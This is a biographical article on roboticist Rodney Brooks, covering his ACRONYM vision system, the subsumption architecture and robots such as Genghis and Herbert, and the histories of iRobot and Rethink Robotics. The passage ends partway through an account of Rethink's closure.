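# Rodney Brooks: his career in robotics, his companies and his public views on AI

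## From Adelaide to Stanford: education and the ACRONYM vision program, 1954 to 1984

Rodney Brooks (born in Adelaide, South Australia, in late 1954) is a roboticist, entrepreneur and well-known critic of inflated claims about artificial intelligence. He studied mathematics in Adelaide, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. There he became known for robots that link sensing directly to action, with little or no central plan. From 1997 to 2007 he directed the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He co-founded companies including iRobot (1990), Rethink Robotics (2008 to 2018) and Robust.AI, where he is chief technology officer. MIT CSAIL's page *Rodney Brooks* lists him as Panasonic Professor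 of Robotics, emeritus.

### Adelaide

Brooks traces his interest in robots to two children's books that he still owns, the *How and Why Wonder Book of Electricity* and the *How and Why Wonder Book of Giant Brains and Robots*. Both are dated 1961, and in *Rodney Brooks*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he guessed that his mother found them in a shop a year or two later. He learned the binary system from them and, at eight or nine, how to build simple circuits. Most of the pictured robots were fanciful, such as human-shaped machines welding under the sea, but some were big arms for moving nuclear material. He spent the rest of his childhood trying to build robots.

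By his own account, Brooks was not very good at the mechanical side, so he mostly built the brains. One was a learning device made from an ice-cube tray and nails, which were about all he could afford. Each well held two nails as electrodes, and when Brooks applied a voltage, a bridge of copper built up between them. Because copper conducts, a connection he had used would presumably carry current more easily the next time, and in this way he could teach the tray a simple network. He later moved on to transistors, and with them logic gates and flip-flops, which are circuits that store a single binary digit.

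He studied pure mathematics at Flinders University, also in Adelaide. The National Academy of Sciences lists his degrees there as a BSc and an MSc. His 1977 master's thesis was on machine learning, the study of programs that improve with experience. He turned to computer vision at Stanford.

### Why vision programs had a world model

Thomas Binford supervised Brooks at Stanford. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) names Brooks, Gerald Agin and Ramakant Nevatia among several Binford students whose work became known as model-based vision. Programs of this kind use stored descriptions of objects' shapes to find those objects in an image.

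Such descriptions are one part of a world model, a description of the surroundings that a program stores and reasons about before it acts. An earlier Stanford thesis, Baumgart's *Geometric Modeling for Computer Vision* (1974), gives a similar definition of a world model as a data structure meant to represent the physical world for some task. Baumgart put images at the bottom of a vision system and the world model at the top, and vision had to connect the two.

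Researchers had good reason to give vision programs prior knowledge of objects, because a flat image leaves open what is in front of the camera. In *Object Representation and Recognition*, Dickinson (1999) gives the simple example of a disk in a video image, which may be a small disk close by or a larger one further off. Nothing in the image can settle which it is, but knowing the usual size of such disks would. David Lowe, who overlapped with Brooks as a student in Binford's laboratory, went further. In *Perceptual Organization and Visual Recognition* (1984), he argued that many visual problems would have too few constraints to be solved at all without prior knowledge of objects.

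The sponsor probably mattered too. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an Image Understanding program in 1976 to develop automatic and semi-automatic analysis of military photographs, and Nilsson counts Brooks's system among the work it supported. At a planning workshop the year before, J. C. R. Licklider had insisted that the program end after five years by demonstrating that it had solved an important defense problem. A program that picks out aircraft in a photograph of an airfield is an obvious candidate for such a demonstration.

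### How ACRONYM worked

*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, Greiner and Binford, 1979) outlines the design of Brooks's program, ACRONYM. A user describes objects in a special modeling language. A rule-based part of the program then works out how those objects should appear from the camera's viewpoint, and a matcher searches for that appearance in an image that other routines have already processed. Brooks's 1981 thesis, *Model-Based Computer Vision*, was also published as a book, although the bibliography VisionBib, in *ACRONYM and SUCCESSOR Papers*, recommends his journal articles over it.

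The building block for the models was the generalized cone, which Binford had introduced in 1971. It is the volume that a flat cross-section passes through as it moves along a line or curve, called the spine, while a sweeping rule determines how its size or shape changes. A circle that moves along a straight spine without changing produces a cylinder, which can represent an oil tank or, roughly, an aircraft's fuselage. If the circle shrinks steadily, the result is an ordinary cone.

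In symbols, let *s* run from 0 at one end of the spine to 1 at the other. A point *x* of the starting cross-section then ends up at

*c(s) + R(s) T(s) x*

where *c(s)* is the position of the spine at *s*, *R(s)* turns the cross-section to face along the spine, and *T(s)* is the sweeping rule, a linear transformation that stretches or shrinks the cross-section in its own plane. This is the scheme in the early version that Brooks, Greiner and Binford (1978) presented at a DARPA workshop on image understanding. A whole object was a graph of such cones. Each had its own coordinate system, and the links recorded how to shift and turn from one part to the next. A user could describe a general oil tank once and then define a particular tank as "just like" it, with the numbers filled in.

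Jets differ in length and wingspan, so a model with fixed dimensions would fit only one type. Brooks therefore allowed a model to contain variables in place of numbers, and set algebraic limits on them. A fuselage, for example, could be between 50 m and 70 m long. Further limits defined narrower classes, so a wide-bodied jet had to meet all the limits for jets in general plus some of its own. The camera's position could also be a set of variables with limits, so the same algebra handled uncertainty about both the object and the viewpoint.

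The next step was to predict how the object would appear in the photograph. With half the numbers unknown, the program could not produce a single drawing to compare with the image. Brooks and his colleagues relied on features that hardly change with viewpoint, which they called quasi-invariants. A long thin cone, such as a runway or fuselage, appears as a long thin strip, or "ribbon", from most directions. An engine parallel to the fuselage stays parallel to it in the image. Circles become ellipses, but only slightly flattened ones at moderate angles, because foreshortening follows the cosine of the tilt. A surface tilted by 20 degrees loses about 6% of its apparent width. In *Model-Based Three-Dimensional Interpretations of Two-Dimensional Images*, Brooks (1983) later described how ACRONYM derived and used such invariants.

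Matching meant finding ribbons in the photograph that fitted the predicted ones, both individually and in their relations to each other (parallel, intersecting, of the same length). A decision based only on local evidence may be wrong, and checking every combination takes too long, so the 1978 design matched coarsely first and in detail afterwards. In the airfield example, runways are some 50 times longer than aircraft, simpler in shape and usually bordered by strong contrast, which makes them quick to find and hard to miss. Once the program had candidate runways, it could look for parked aircraft in a small area near them.

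The final step ran the reasoning backwards, from the image to the model. An invented example shows how. A camera with a focal length of 0.1 m looks straight down, from somewhere between 1,000 and 1,200 m, at an aircraft between 50 and 70 m long. For a camera in that position,

image length = focal length × real length ÷ height.

The shortest aircraft seen from the greatest height gives 0.1 × 50 ÷ 1,200, or about 4.2 mm. The longest seen from the lowest height gives 7.0 mm. The program therefore predicts a ribbon 4.2 to 7.0 mm long, and the matcher can ignore anything outside that range.

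Suppose ACRONYM finds a ribbon 6.5 mm long. The aircraft's real length must then be 0.065 times the camera's height. Since the height is at least 1,000 m, the aircraft is at least 65 m long, and since the aircraft is at most 70 m long, the camera is at most about 1,077 m up. The tighter height limit also applies to everything else in the same photograph. A second ribbon of 5.0 mm could previously have been an aircraft 50 to 60 m long, but now the aircraft can be no longer than about 53.8 m. If the user has set a minimum length of 55 m for some class of jet, no values satisfy all the inequalities, so the second aircraft cannot belong to that class.

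### The airport photographs

Brooks tried ACRONYM on aerial photographs of airports. Dickinson describes the task as locating any jet aircraft in the picture and then determining their type, such as whether they were wide-bodied. The program did find and label jets, but the published results were interpretations of individual photographs rather than a score over a large collection, so they don't include an error rate. Dickinson also notes that the task assumed nothing blocked the view of the aircraft and that the program had the camera's approximate height and direction from the start.

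This was a fair test of a narrow question. The photographs were real, with the broken and spurious edges that real images produce, and telling a wide-bodied jet from a narrower one depends on size and proportion, which the algebra was meant to handle. The results reasonably support the idea that a three-dimensional description, written with no particular image in mind, can predict images well enough to guide a search, and that measurements can then make the description more precise.

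They show much less about vision in general, because airports suit this method unusually well. Aircraft are rigid, symmetrical and made of parts that are nearly cylinders, and from above they lie on a flat surface at a known distance and seldom overlap. A person had also described every class of object beforehand. A dog asleep on a sofa meets almost none of these conditions. Some of the restrictions were also in the code, at least early on. In 1978 the routines for working out which surfaces are visible covered only single convex parts, and Brooks and his colleagues still planned to add support for partly hidden objects. The program also worked from still photographs, and nobody needed to act on its answer before the scene changed.

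Later work addressed these assumptions one at a time. Lowe's 1984 thesis gave a method for calculating the viewpoint from a few tentative matches between object and image, so the viewpoint no longer had to be known in advance. The method also tolerated noise and partly hidden objects. But in the Lowe task that Dickinson describes, the program is told what the object is (a razor) and only has to find its position and orientation. Seventeen years after Brooks's thesis, Das and Bhanu (1998) were still building a system to recognize aircraft in aerial photographs, described in *A System for Model-Based Object Recognition in Perspective Aerial Images*. They attributed the difficulty to occlusion, which was assumed not to occur in the ACRONYM task, and to shadow, clutter and degraded images.

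Other critics questioned what vision is for. Nilsson quotes Yiannis Aloimonos of the University of Maryland, who held that the goal of vision is action, so a system needs only descriptions suited to a limited set of tasks. Patricia Churchland, V. S. Ramachandran and Terrence Sejnowski asked whether a perfect internal copy of the three-dimensional world was necessary. This criticism only partly fits ACRONYM. The program searched for objects a user had described and never tried to reconstruct a whole scene. But it relied entirely on an explicit geometric model, and no action depended on the result. Brooks has since made a similar criticism of today's image-labeling networks, which, like ACRONYM, work from single snapshots. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that taking a single snapshot is not perceiving the world.

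Researchers disagree about how much of the approach survived. An official of the DARPA program counted ACRONYM among its accomplishments in 1985, and Binford's group was still publishing on a successor system, named SUCCESSOR, in 1996. Nilsson thinks models still play an important role in computer vision, but he also reports that one prominent vision researcher said what remained of model-based vision was "close to zero", and that another said most robots of the time relied on "vision hacks". He quotes no argument for either remark, but it is hard to name a product or a standard method that descends directly from ACRONYM.

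### Four posts in three years

After his doctorate, Brooks worked as a research scientist, first in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and then in artificial intelligence at MIT, according to the National Academy of Sciences. His 1983 article on ACRONYM lists the addresses of both the Stanford and the MIT artificial intelligence laboratories. He returned to Stanford in 1983 as a faculty member. Lowe, then in his last year as a student, thanked Brooks for helping him finish his thesis, and Brooks signed it as one of the examiners, as did Brooks's own former supervisor. In 1984 Brooks joined the MIT faculty, where he soon began building robots that had no central world model.

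## Robots in the MIT laboratory and the directorship, 1984 to 2010

### Giving up the world model

Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in late 1984. The best-known earlier robots (Shakey at SRI in California, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse) all used a program to turn sensor readings into a two- or three-dimensional model of the world. A planner worked out a route inside the model, and the robot followed it. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks complained that these robots were painfully slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and researchers had partly arranged their surroundings to suit them. Perception and modeling took up most of the computing time. The surroundings also had to stay mostly still. The Cart failed because shadows moved with the sun and threw off its estimate of its position.

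In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks criticized the quest for a general-purpose vision system that delivers complete symbolic descriptions of the world, and cited his own Stanford article on ACRONYM, the subject of his thesis work, as an example. He argued that the right description depends on the task. A program needs to represent boxes and what is above what to reach some bananas, but it needs quite a different description to tell whether they are rotten.

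The change seems to have started as engineering rather than philosophy. By Brooks's account, he developed his new method by repeatedly trying to program a robot to avoid collisions in a place full of people, and he noticed the similarities to biology later. In his first paper on the method, which was milder than the ones that followed, he called map making crucial and required the robot to model the world in three dimensions.

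### The subsumption architecture

That paper began as an MIT memo by Brooks (1985) and appeared in a journal as *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Brooks divided the control problem into levels of behavior. Most robot builders divided it into stages such as sensing, mapping, planning and motor control, and their robots could do nothing until every stage worked. At level 0 Brooks's robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. He had not yet built the other five levels, which ran from making maps to reasoning about how objects behave.

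Brooks built and debugged level 0 as a complete control system, then added level 1 on top without altering level 0, and added later levels the same way. This design is called the subsumption architecture. The lower levels keep running, and a higher level takes over part of their role by interfering with their messages. If the higher level produces nothing in time, the lower levels still control the robot.

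Each layer consists of small modules that are finite state machines, meaning that each is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. A module can also store a few values. Modules send each other messages over one-way "wires", with no shared memory or central controller. An input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites one that the module has not yet read. Brooks reported that messages got lost quite often.

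One module can interfere with another in two ways:

- To inhibit a module, a wire from elsewhere ends at its output and blocks its messages for a set time.
- To suppress a module's usual input, a wire ends at that input, blocks the normal messages and supplies its own in their place.

In later robots the effect lasted only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

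The obstacle avoidance is simple vector addition. The program treats each point that the sonar detects as a source of repulsion, which weakens with the square of the distance. It then adds the direction in which a higher layer is trying to steer. In symbols, the robot moves along

*F = h − k Σ uᵢ / rᵢ²*

where *h* is the desired heading, *rᵢ* is the distance to the *i*-th detected point, *uᵢ* is an arrow of length 1 from the robot towards that point, and *k* sets the strength of the repulsion. At level 0 there is no *h*, and the robot simply backs away from whatever comes near.

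### When a person steps in the way

When a level 2 module called Whenlook detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds, it inhibits the wandering and starts a search for open space. Brooks intended to use a pair of cameras for the search, but the vision module was unfinished, so a sonar routine replaced it and usually chose the most distant point in the room. Another module, Pathplan, receives the result as an angle and a distance, such as 6 m straight ahead. It sends a heading to Avoid, a level 1 module, where this heading suppresses the random ones from Wander. Avoid adds the repulsion from nearby obstacles, and the robot sets off as Avoid's command suppresses the level 0 command to run away.

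When a person steps directly in front of the robot, the level 0 module Collide, which has no information about the destination, sends a halt signal and the robot stops. Another module uses the wheel readings to total the robot's movements. Pathplan uses this total to calculate the current direction of the goal and sends a new heading, which Avoid adjusts to steer the robot away from the person.

As an invented example, let *h* have length 1 and *k* be 0.5, with distances in meters, and let the person now be 1 m away, 30 degrees to the right. The repulsion then has strength 0.5. Adding it to the heading gives an arrow that points 0.57 forward and 0.25 to the left, so the robot turns about 24 degrees left. If the person were 2 m away, the repulsion would be a quarter as strong and the turn only about 4 degrees. Once the robot is past, Pathplan steers it back towards the goal. No module ever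 represents a person or searches a map for a new route.

The method fails when the person stands straight ahead, because the repulsion cancels the heading completely at about 0.7 m and Avoid issues no command. Brooks saw the same thing happen when a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall. The robot sat still until Whenlook detected that it was idle and started a search for a different goal. The search gets the robot moving again but abandons the original destination, even if a nearby open door would have led there.

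### Allen and Genghis

The robot in the 1986 paper, which Brooks later called Allen, was about 43 cm across and 76 cm high, with a ring of 12 sonar sensors and two cameras. A computer elsewhere in the building did most of the processing over a radio link. Allen had wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for "a few hours" without hitting anything, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. With only level 0 running, two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 2 running, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal.

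This is good evidence that the layers worked together, but of little else. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or compare the robot with one that plans. Brooks later wrote that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, but he gave no figures, and the Cart used cameras rather than sonar.

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis, a six-legged walking robot that was 35 cm long, weighed about 1 kg and had two motors on each leg. Its control network of 57 finite state machines ran on four small onboard processors with about 1 kilobyte of working memory in total.

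Much of Genghis's walking came from reflexes, with very little central coordination. Whenever a leg was up, one module swung it forward and another brought it down. A single shared module added up the swing angles of all six legs and adjusted them until the sum was zero. If one leg swung forward 25 degrees, for example, the other five would each move back 5 degrees and, being on the ground, push the body forward. One more module triggered the legs to lift in order, either three at a time every 1.2 seconds or one at a time every 0.4 seconds.

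Brooks built the network in eight steps. He tested some of them by driving the robot over a 5 cm obstacle for 12 seconds and recording how much its tilt readings varied. The table gives the standard deviation of the readings for pitch (front to back) and roll (side to side). The running totals follow from his description of each step.

| Step | Machines added | Total | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
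| Stand up | 12 | 12 | The legs hold a standing position |
| Simple walk | 20 | 32 | Genghis walks but does not adjust to the ground: pitch 3.592, roll 0.624 |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | A leg under too much load gives way a little: pitch 2.325, roll 0.451 |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | A leg that meets resistance as it swings forward lifts higher on the next step |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | The front legs lift higher when a whisker touches an obstacle |
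| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Force balancing switches off for some legs on steep tilts: pitch 1.921, roll 0.458 |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Genghis walks only when infrared sensors detect movement nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Genghis turns towards the movement and can follow a slow walker |

Pitch varied 47% less after the sixth step than in the simple walk, and Brooks achieved this without rewriting any earlier part. But the sixth step was partly a repair, because on a steep tilt force balancing made the heavily loaded legs give way, so the robot sagged and tilted further. The new machines had to inhibit force balancing to prevent this. Layers can evidently interfere with each other, and here a person had to find and fix the problem. In 1990 Brooks listed combining more than about a dozen behaviors among his unsolved problems.

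In another experiment, Pattie Maes and Brooks replaced some of the hand design with learning. They programmed an early six-legged robot to learn when to use each leg's behaviors, and a switch on its belly provided negative feedback. After about 20 trials per leg over a minute or two, it reliably walked with three legs raised at a time.

### What a demonstration can establish

Brooks's way of building robots became known as behavior-based robotics. Perhaps its most impressive early product was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed to wander around offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behavior modules did not communicate with each other. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm started to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, so a person could hand the robot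 a can. A full hand also switched Herbert to a second set of turning rules, which took it back to where it started.

Brooks reported tens of trials in which Herbert found cans, more than 100 in which it picked one up, and many hours of navigation. It performed the whole task from start to finish only once, in a final run, partly because its chips worked loose in their sockets within 15 minutes on average.

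A single run by Herbert is enough to refute the claim that a robot can't fetch a can without a map and a plan. Brooks likewise used Genghis as an existence proof in a debate about whether insects need central control to walk. But a single run can't show how often the method would succeed, whether a planning robot would have done better, or whether the method extends to harder tasks. The builders also chose the task and the building, though Brooks deserves credit for using ordinary offices with people walking through them, a much harder test than earlier robots had faced. In 1991 he wrote that nobody could yet say whether his approach or symbolic AI would scale to arbitrarily complex systems.

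### Elephants and chess

By then Brooks was making a much larger claim about intelligence in general. Elephants Don't Play Chess contrasts two hypotheses. The symbol system hypothesis, which Brooks took from Herbert Simon, is that intelligence operates on symbols supplied by perception. Brooks's own physical grounding hypothesis is that an intelligent system's representations must be tied to the world through sensors and motors. He added that in his experience the need for traditional symbols then soon disappears, because "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, but the robot has to sense the right things often enough.

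His main supporting argument comes from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. He considered whether symbols were instead the key invention and sped up everything afterwards, but rejected this because symbol-based robots performed worse than his. Neither step is very convincing. Evolution was not directed at reasoning, so the time reasoning took to appear is a poor measure of its difficulty, and the robot comparison is based on a handful of machines with different sensors and tasks.

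"Elephants Don't Play Chess" answers a common complaint about what his robots couldn't do. Brooks argued that nobody dismisses a medical program because it can't climb mountains, and that it is equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defense of his research, but it doesn't show that the research will eventually produce a machine that can play chess. Brooks more or less admitted this when he wrote that traditional AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds, while his side had shown simple tasks in complicated ones, and that each hoped its results would generalize.

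Brooks finished his best-known statement of the position, Intelligence without Representation, in 1987 and published it in 1991. In it he argued that intelligent behavior does not require explicit internal representations that a program can manipulate. Each layer can extract only the aspects of the world relevant to it.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted the goal of studying complete agents in real environments but argued that this did not require robots. It proposed operating systems and databases as test beds, since software experiments need less money and expertise and avoid many difficulties that it treated as peripheral. Brooks would presumably have answered that those difficulties were central to the research.

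### Kirsh's objection

The most detailed philosophical criticism came from David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper, Kirsh asked whether 97% of human activity really is free of concepts, as he took Brooks to hold. For Kirsh, having a concept includes identifying a property that several objects share and being able to combine it freely with other ideas, including ideas about things that haven't happened.

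Kirsh conceded that some tasks can be done without thinking ahead. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece either fits or it doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the board can guide each move. He thought researchers should find out how much of life is like this. But a person making tea for guests has to bring the right number of cups and stack the tray so that it stays stable on the walk to the parlor, and can't do either just by looking at the nearest cup. Perception alone also doesn't explain how people use advice. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect crutches and can recognize him from further away. Kirsh also doubted that a hand controller tuned to the red streak and shiny circle of a Coke can would be much use with a coffee cup, because the robot would need a more abstract description of both objects to recognize what they have in common.

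Part of the dispute is over what counts as a representation. Kirsh pointed out that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with features of the world, and on a loose definition those signals are representations. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks answered critics who accused him of banning representation altogether, though he didn't name Kirsh. He said he rejected only traditional representations and explicit representations of goals.

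His evidence was Toto, a robot by his student Maja Matarić. Toto followed walls and corridors, and each time it detected a new landmark, a free group of state machines assigned itself to that place and linked to the groups for neighboring places. A user chose a destination by pressing a button. Activation then spread from the destination's group through the links, and when it reached the group for Toto's current position, it indicated which way to go next. Toto could therefore head for a place beyond the range of its sensors without a central program to read its map.

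Kirsh had revised his paper in January 1988, before the work on Toto was published. The robot meets part of his objection by showing that memory and goals don't need central symbols, but it doesn't resolve the problem of taking advice. A person who hears that a corridor is closed until Tuesday can immediately use that fact in any number of plans, while Toto could not take it in unless someone extended its network. Brooks answered this kind of worry by predicting that thought and consciousness would emerge as robots and their surroundings became more complex, without anyone programming them in. He called the matter an empirical question, and on the evidence of these robots Kirsh had the stronger case.

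### Reactions with a planner on top

Some critics suggested that Brooks privately accepted the need for a hybrid, with symbolic reasoning added on top of fast reactions, and was exaggerating to win people over. He denied this. By 1990 other researchers were building such hybrids, Ronald Arkin and Tom Mitchell on real robots and James Firby in simulation. Brooks thought that they had gained a little performance and only postponed the point at which the reasoning would fail.

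Many robot builders still used planning. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credits Brooks with setting off a "firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots, but describes a three-layer design that brings planning back. The bottom layer links sensors to motors much as Brooks's layers did. A slow planner sits at the top, and a middle layer turns its plans into sequences of reactions. With a map, such a robot can plan a route round the wall and through the door, which Allen could not do. If a person steps in front of it on the way, the bottom layer responds without waiting for a new plan.

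Brooks meanwhile moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid one, which became known as Cog. Brooks and Stein (1993) set out the plan in *Building Brains for Bodies*. One large parallel computer would control the robot's vision, hearing, speech and skilled hands, and the robot would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience, with tasks that became gradually more abstract. This was the right kind of experiment for his dispute with Kirsh. Cog's builders got it to coordinate its eyes, head and arms, but it never came close to the abstract tasks they had planned.

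### Director, 1997 to 2007

Brooks became director of the AI Laboratory in 1997. In 2003 it merged with MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science to form CSAIL, and he was the founding director of the combined laboratory until 2007. CSAIL moved into the new Stata Center in 2004, which put the two groups in the same building.

Two of Brooks's doctoral students, Matarić and Lynne Parker, worked on groups of robots, a subject he had listed in 1991 as one of the main open areas for his approach. Another, Cynthia Breazeal, worked on Cog and built Kismet, a robotic head that responded to people with facial expressions. Yoky Matsuoka, Holly Yanco and Charles Isbell also wrote their doctoral theses under him. Colin Angle, who did much of the electronics for Genghis as an undergraduate, later co-founded iRobot with Brooks and Helen Greiner.

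Brooks went on leave from MIT in 2008, the year he co-founded Rethink Robotics, and his service on the faculty ended in 2010.

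## Three robot companies and what became of their products

Brooks began founding companies long before he left MIT, and three of them sold robots. A laboratory robot like Herbert had to succeed only once to demonstrate an idea, but customers expect a robot to work every day without its builders present.

He also helped found Lucid (1984), which developed a compiler for the programming language Common Lisp; Artificial Creatures (1991), which worked on toys; and Robotic Ventures (2000), which invested in robot companies. Brooks's *Companies* gives these dates, but his slides for a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, give 1992 for Artificial Creatures and 1999 for Robotic Ventures.

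### iRobot

Brooks, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner founded IS Robotics in 1990, and it became iRobot in 1997 when it merged with Artificial Creatures. Brooks was chief technology officer until 2008 and a board member until 2011, according to Crowe's *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (2019).

The original business was planetary rovers. In 1989 Brooks and Anita Flynn had proposed exploring Mars with small rovers rather than the large ones then in development. Brooks later traced Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, to a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that involved Angle. Rovers did not support the company. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brooks counted 14 failed business models before two products succeeded in 2002.

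One of iRobot's products was the PackBot, a remote-controlled military robot. Its tank-like tracks let it cross rubble and climb stairs. Brooks estimated that iRobot had sent about 6,500 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2011 to deal with roadside bombs. In March of that year, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Brooks recalled in a Luckbox interview that iRobot shipped six robots there within 48 hours and trained the power company's staff. PackBots opened doors, drove up rubble-covered stairs and pointed their cameras at pressure and temperature gauges in highly radioactive parts of the plant.

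Brooks is prouder of the PackBot's use at Fukushima than of anything else he has done. He attributes its success to nine years of use in harsh conditions. He contrasts it with Honda's walking robot, which had far more publicity but, he said, "couldn't do a thing" there. His explanation is plausible, but the PackBot is weak evidence for his theory of robot control because a person steered it.

The other success was the Roomba, a disk-shaped vacuum cleaner that moves around a home by itself. A rival machine, the Electrolux Trilobite, cost 2,000 euros. iRobot wanted to sell the Roomba for $200, which left about 50 cents for computing. Brooks visited small companies in Taiwan and Hong Kong that made stripped-down processors for things like handheld games and birthday cards, and eventually found a chip from Winbond with 512 bytes of working memory, about half as much as Genghis had.

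So little memory nearly rules out a world model. Even a bare floor plan of an 80 m² apartment, with one bit to mark each 10 cm square as free or blocked, would take 1,000 bytes. Behavior-based control doesn't need a floor plan. In a 2015 interview, which the Australian engineering magazine *create* republished in *Rethink Robotics revisited* (2018), Brooks called the Roomba "explicitly based on behaviour-based programming". He said that it searches the surrounding area when it finds dirt, unwinds itself when a power cord winds around its brushes, frees itself when it gets stuck, and follows a beacon to its dock when the battery runs low. This design draws on the subsumption architecture, in that a particular situation triggers a behavior that takes over from ordinary cleaning. Brooks added that behavior-based programs no longer had to consist of finite state machines.

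The Roomba went on sale on September 18, 2002. iRobot had built 70,000 of them, about three times what its board had authorized, and sold them all by Christmas. The company went public in 2005 and had sold about 14 million Roombas by 2015. In a mid-2026 blog post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks writes that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. That is presumably the total it has ever sold, including robots since thrown away.

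These sales are much better evidence than anything from the MIT laboratory that behavior-based control can work unattended in places its designers never saw. But vacuuming is a forgiving chore because floors are flat and a Roomba that misses some crumbs is still useful, as Sacra's *Roomba proved appliance robots work* points out. iRobot never found a second chore on the same scale. Brooks said in 2021 that the company had always been looking for the next home robot and that the Roomba was still its main product.

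The Roomba has since acquired a world model. The Max 775, which iRobot launched in the United States in July 2026 for $1,000, maps the home with a laser scanner and avoids obstacles with cameras, according to Davis (2026) in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*. The original design made sense for a 50-cent chip, but once memory and sensors were cheap, it made sense for a robot that has to cover every room to keep a map.

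By the time of that launch, iRobot had a new owner. iRobot's revenue reached $1.565 billion in 2021, according to Sacra, and later fell. The company took out a $200 million loan in July 2023, and a planned sale to Amazon collapsed in January 2024 over antitrust concerns. Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of the company's bankruptcy case, records that the lenders transferred the loan in November 2025 to a subsidiary of Picea, the Chinese company that was iRobot's main manufacturer.

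iRobot filed for bankruptcy on December 14, 2025. Picea exchanged about $190 million of debt for all of the new shares, according to ElevenFlo, and the old shares became worthless. The deal closed on January 23, 2026. In its announcement, iRobot (2026) said it would keep its headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, and put a separate American subsidiary in charge of protecting US customers' data. Some of the founders had worried about Chinese ownership of a company with robots in so many American homes, as Demaitre (2026) reports in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*. New products have continued to appear, including the two-robot Roomba Duo in September 2026.

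Brooks had left iRobot's board 14 years before the company's bankruptcy. Demaitre attributes iRobot's troubles to falling revenue, difficulty in diversifying and the failed sale to Amazon, none of which is strong evidence against the way the early Roombas worked.

### Rethink Robotics

Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 as Heartland Robotics, and Brooks served as its chairman and chief technology officer. The idea came from the Chinese factories that made the Roomba, where Brooks saw signs in 2004 that labor would become scarce. Some manufacturers were losing 20% of their workers every month. Ordinary industrial robots couldn't fill the gap at small firms, because each installation took extensive planning.

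In 2012 the company took the name Rethink Robotics and launched Baxter, a two-armed collaborative robot designed to work safely beside people without a cage. Workers could teach Baxter a job without writing code, by taking hold of an arm and showing it what to do while a screen displayed the robot's interpretation of the task. When Baxter was working, the screen showed a pair of eyes that looked wherever an arm was about to move, so the motion didn't startle people nearby. Some customers hated the eyes, so Rethink let them display graphs instead.

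Much of the safety came from springs. Each joint had a series elastic actuator, in which a spring sits between the gearbox and the part of the arm that it moves. If the arm hits someone, the spring gives, and the robot has more time to brake. The spring also works as a force sensor, because it twists in proportion to the load:

*τ = kθ*

where *τ* is the torque (turning force) at the joint, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *θ* is the angle of twist. Suppose, as an invented example, that *k* is 300 newton-meters per radian and the twist is 0.02 radians, or just over 1 degree. The torque is then 6 newton-meters. At the end of an arm 0.6 m long, that is a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar. The robot can stop when it detects this push, or it can use it to work by touch, sliding a part along a surface until the part meets an edge.

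But the spring also makes the arm less accurate. In the same example, the twist moves the end of the arm by 12 mm, and the software has to correct for this as the arm moves. Factory customers were used to robots that return to the same point within 0.1 mm.

Rethink raised $150 million from investors including Goldman Sachs and GE Ventures. Baxter cost $25,000. Sawyer, a smaller and more precise robot with one arm, followed in 2015. Brooks remembers its price as $35,000, while Paul Maeder, an investor who sat on the board, put it at about $26,000 with accessories. When the American company Teradyne bought the Danish firm Universal Robots in 2015, Universal had sold more than 4,000 collaborative arms. Rethink had shipped only several hundred Baxters, mostly to universities, according to Robohub's *What's the legacy of Rethink Robotics*. Rethink closed on October 3, 2018, according to Crowe's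 *Industry reaction to Rethink Robotics shutdown* (2018).

Brooks told his version on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had wanted a $3,000 robot with plastic gears, for businesses that would never have bought a robot arm before. The plastic gears turned slightly unevenly, which made force control difficult. An engineer promised metal gears in six weeks, but they took two years. The chief executive then insisted on a second arm.

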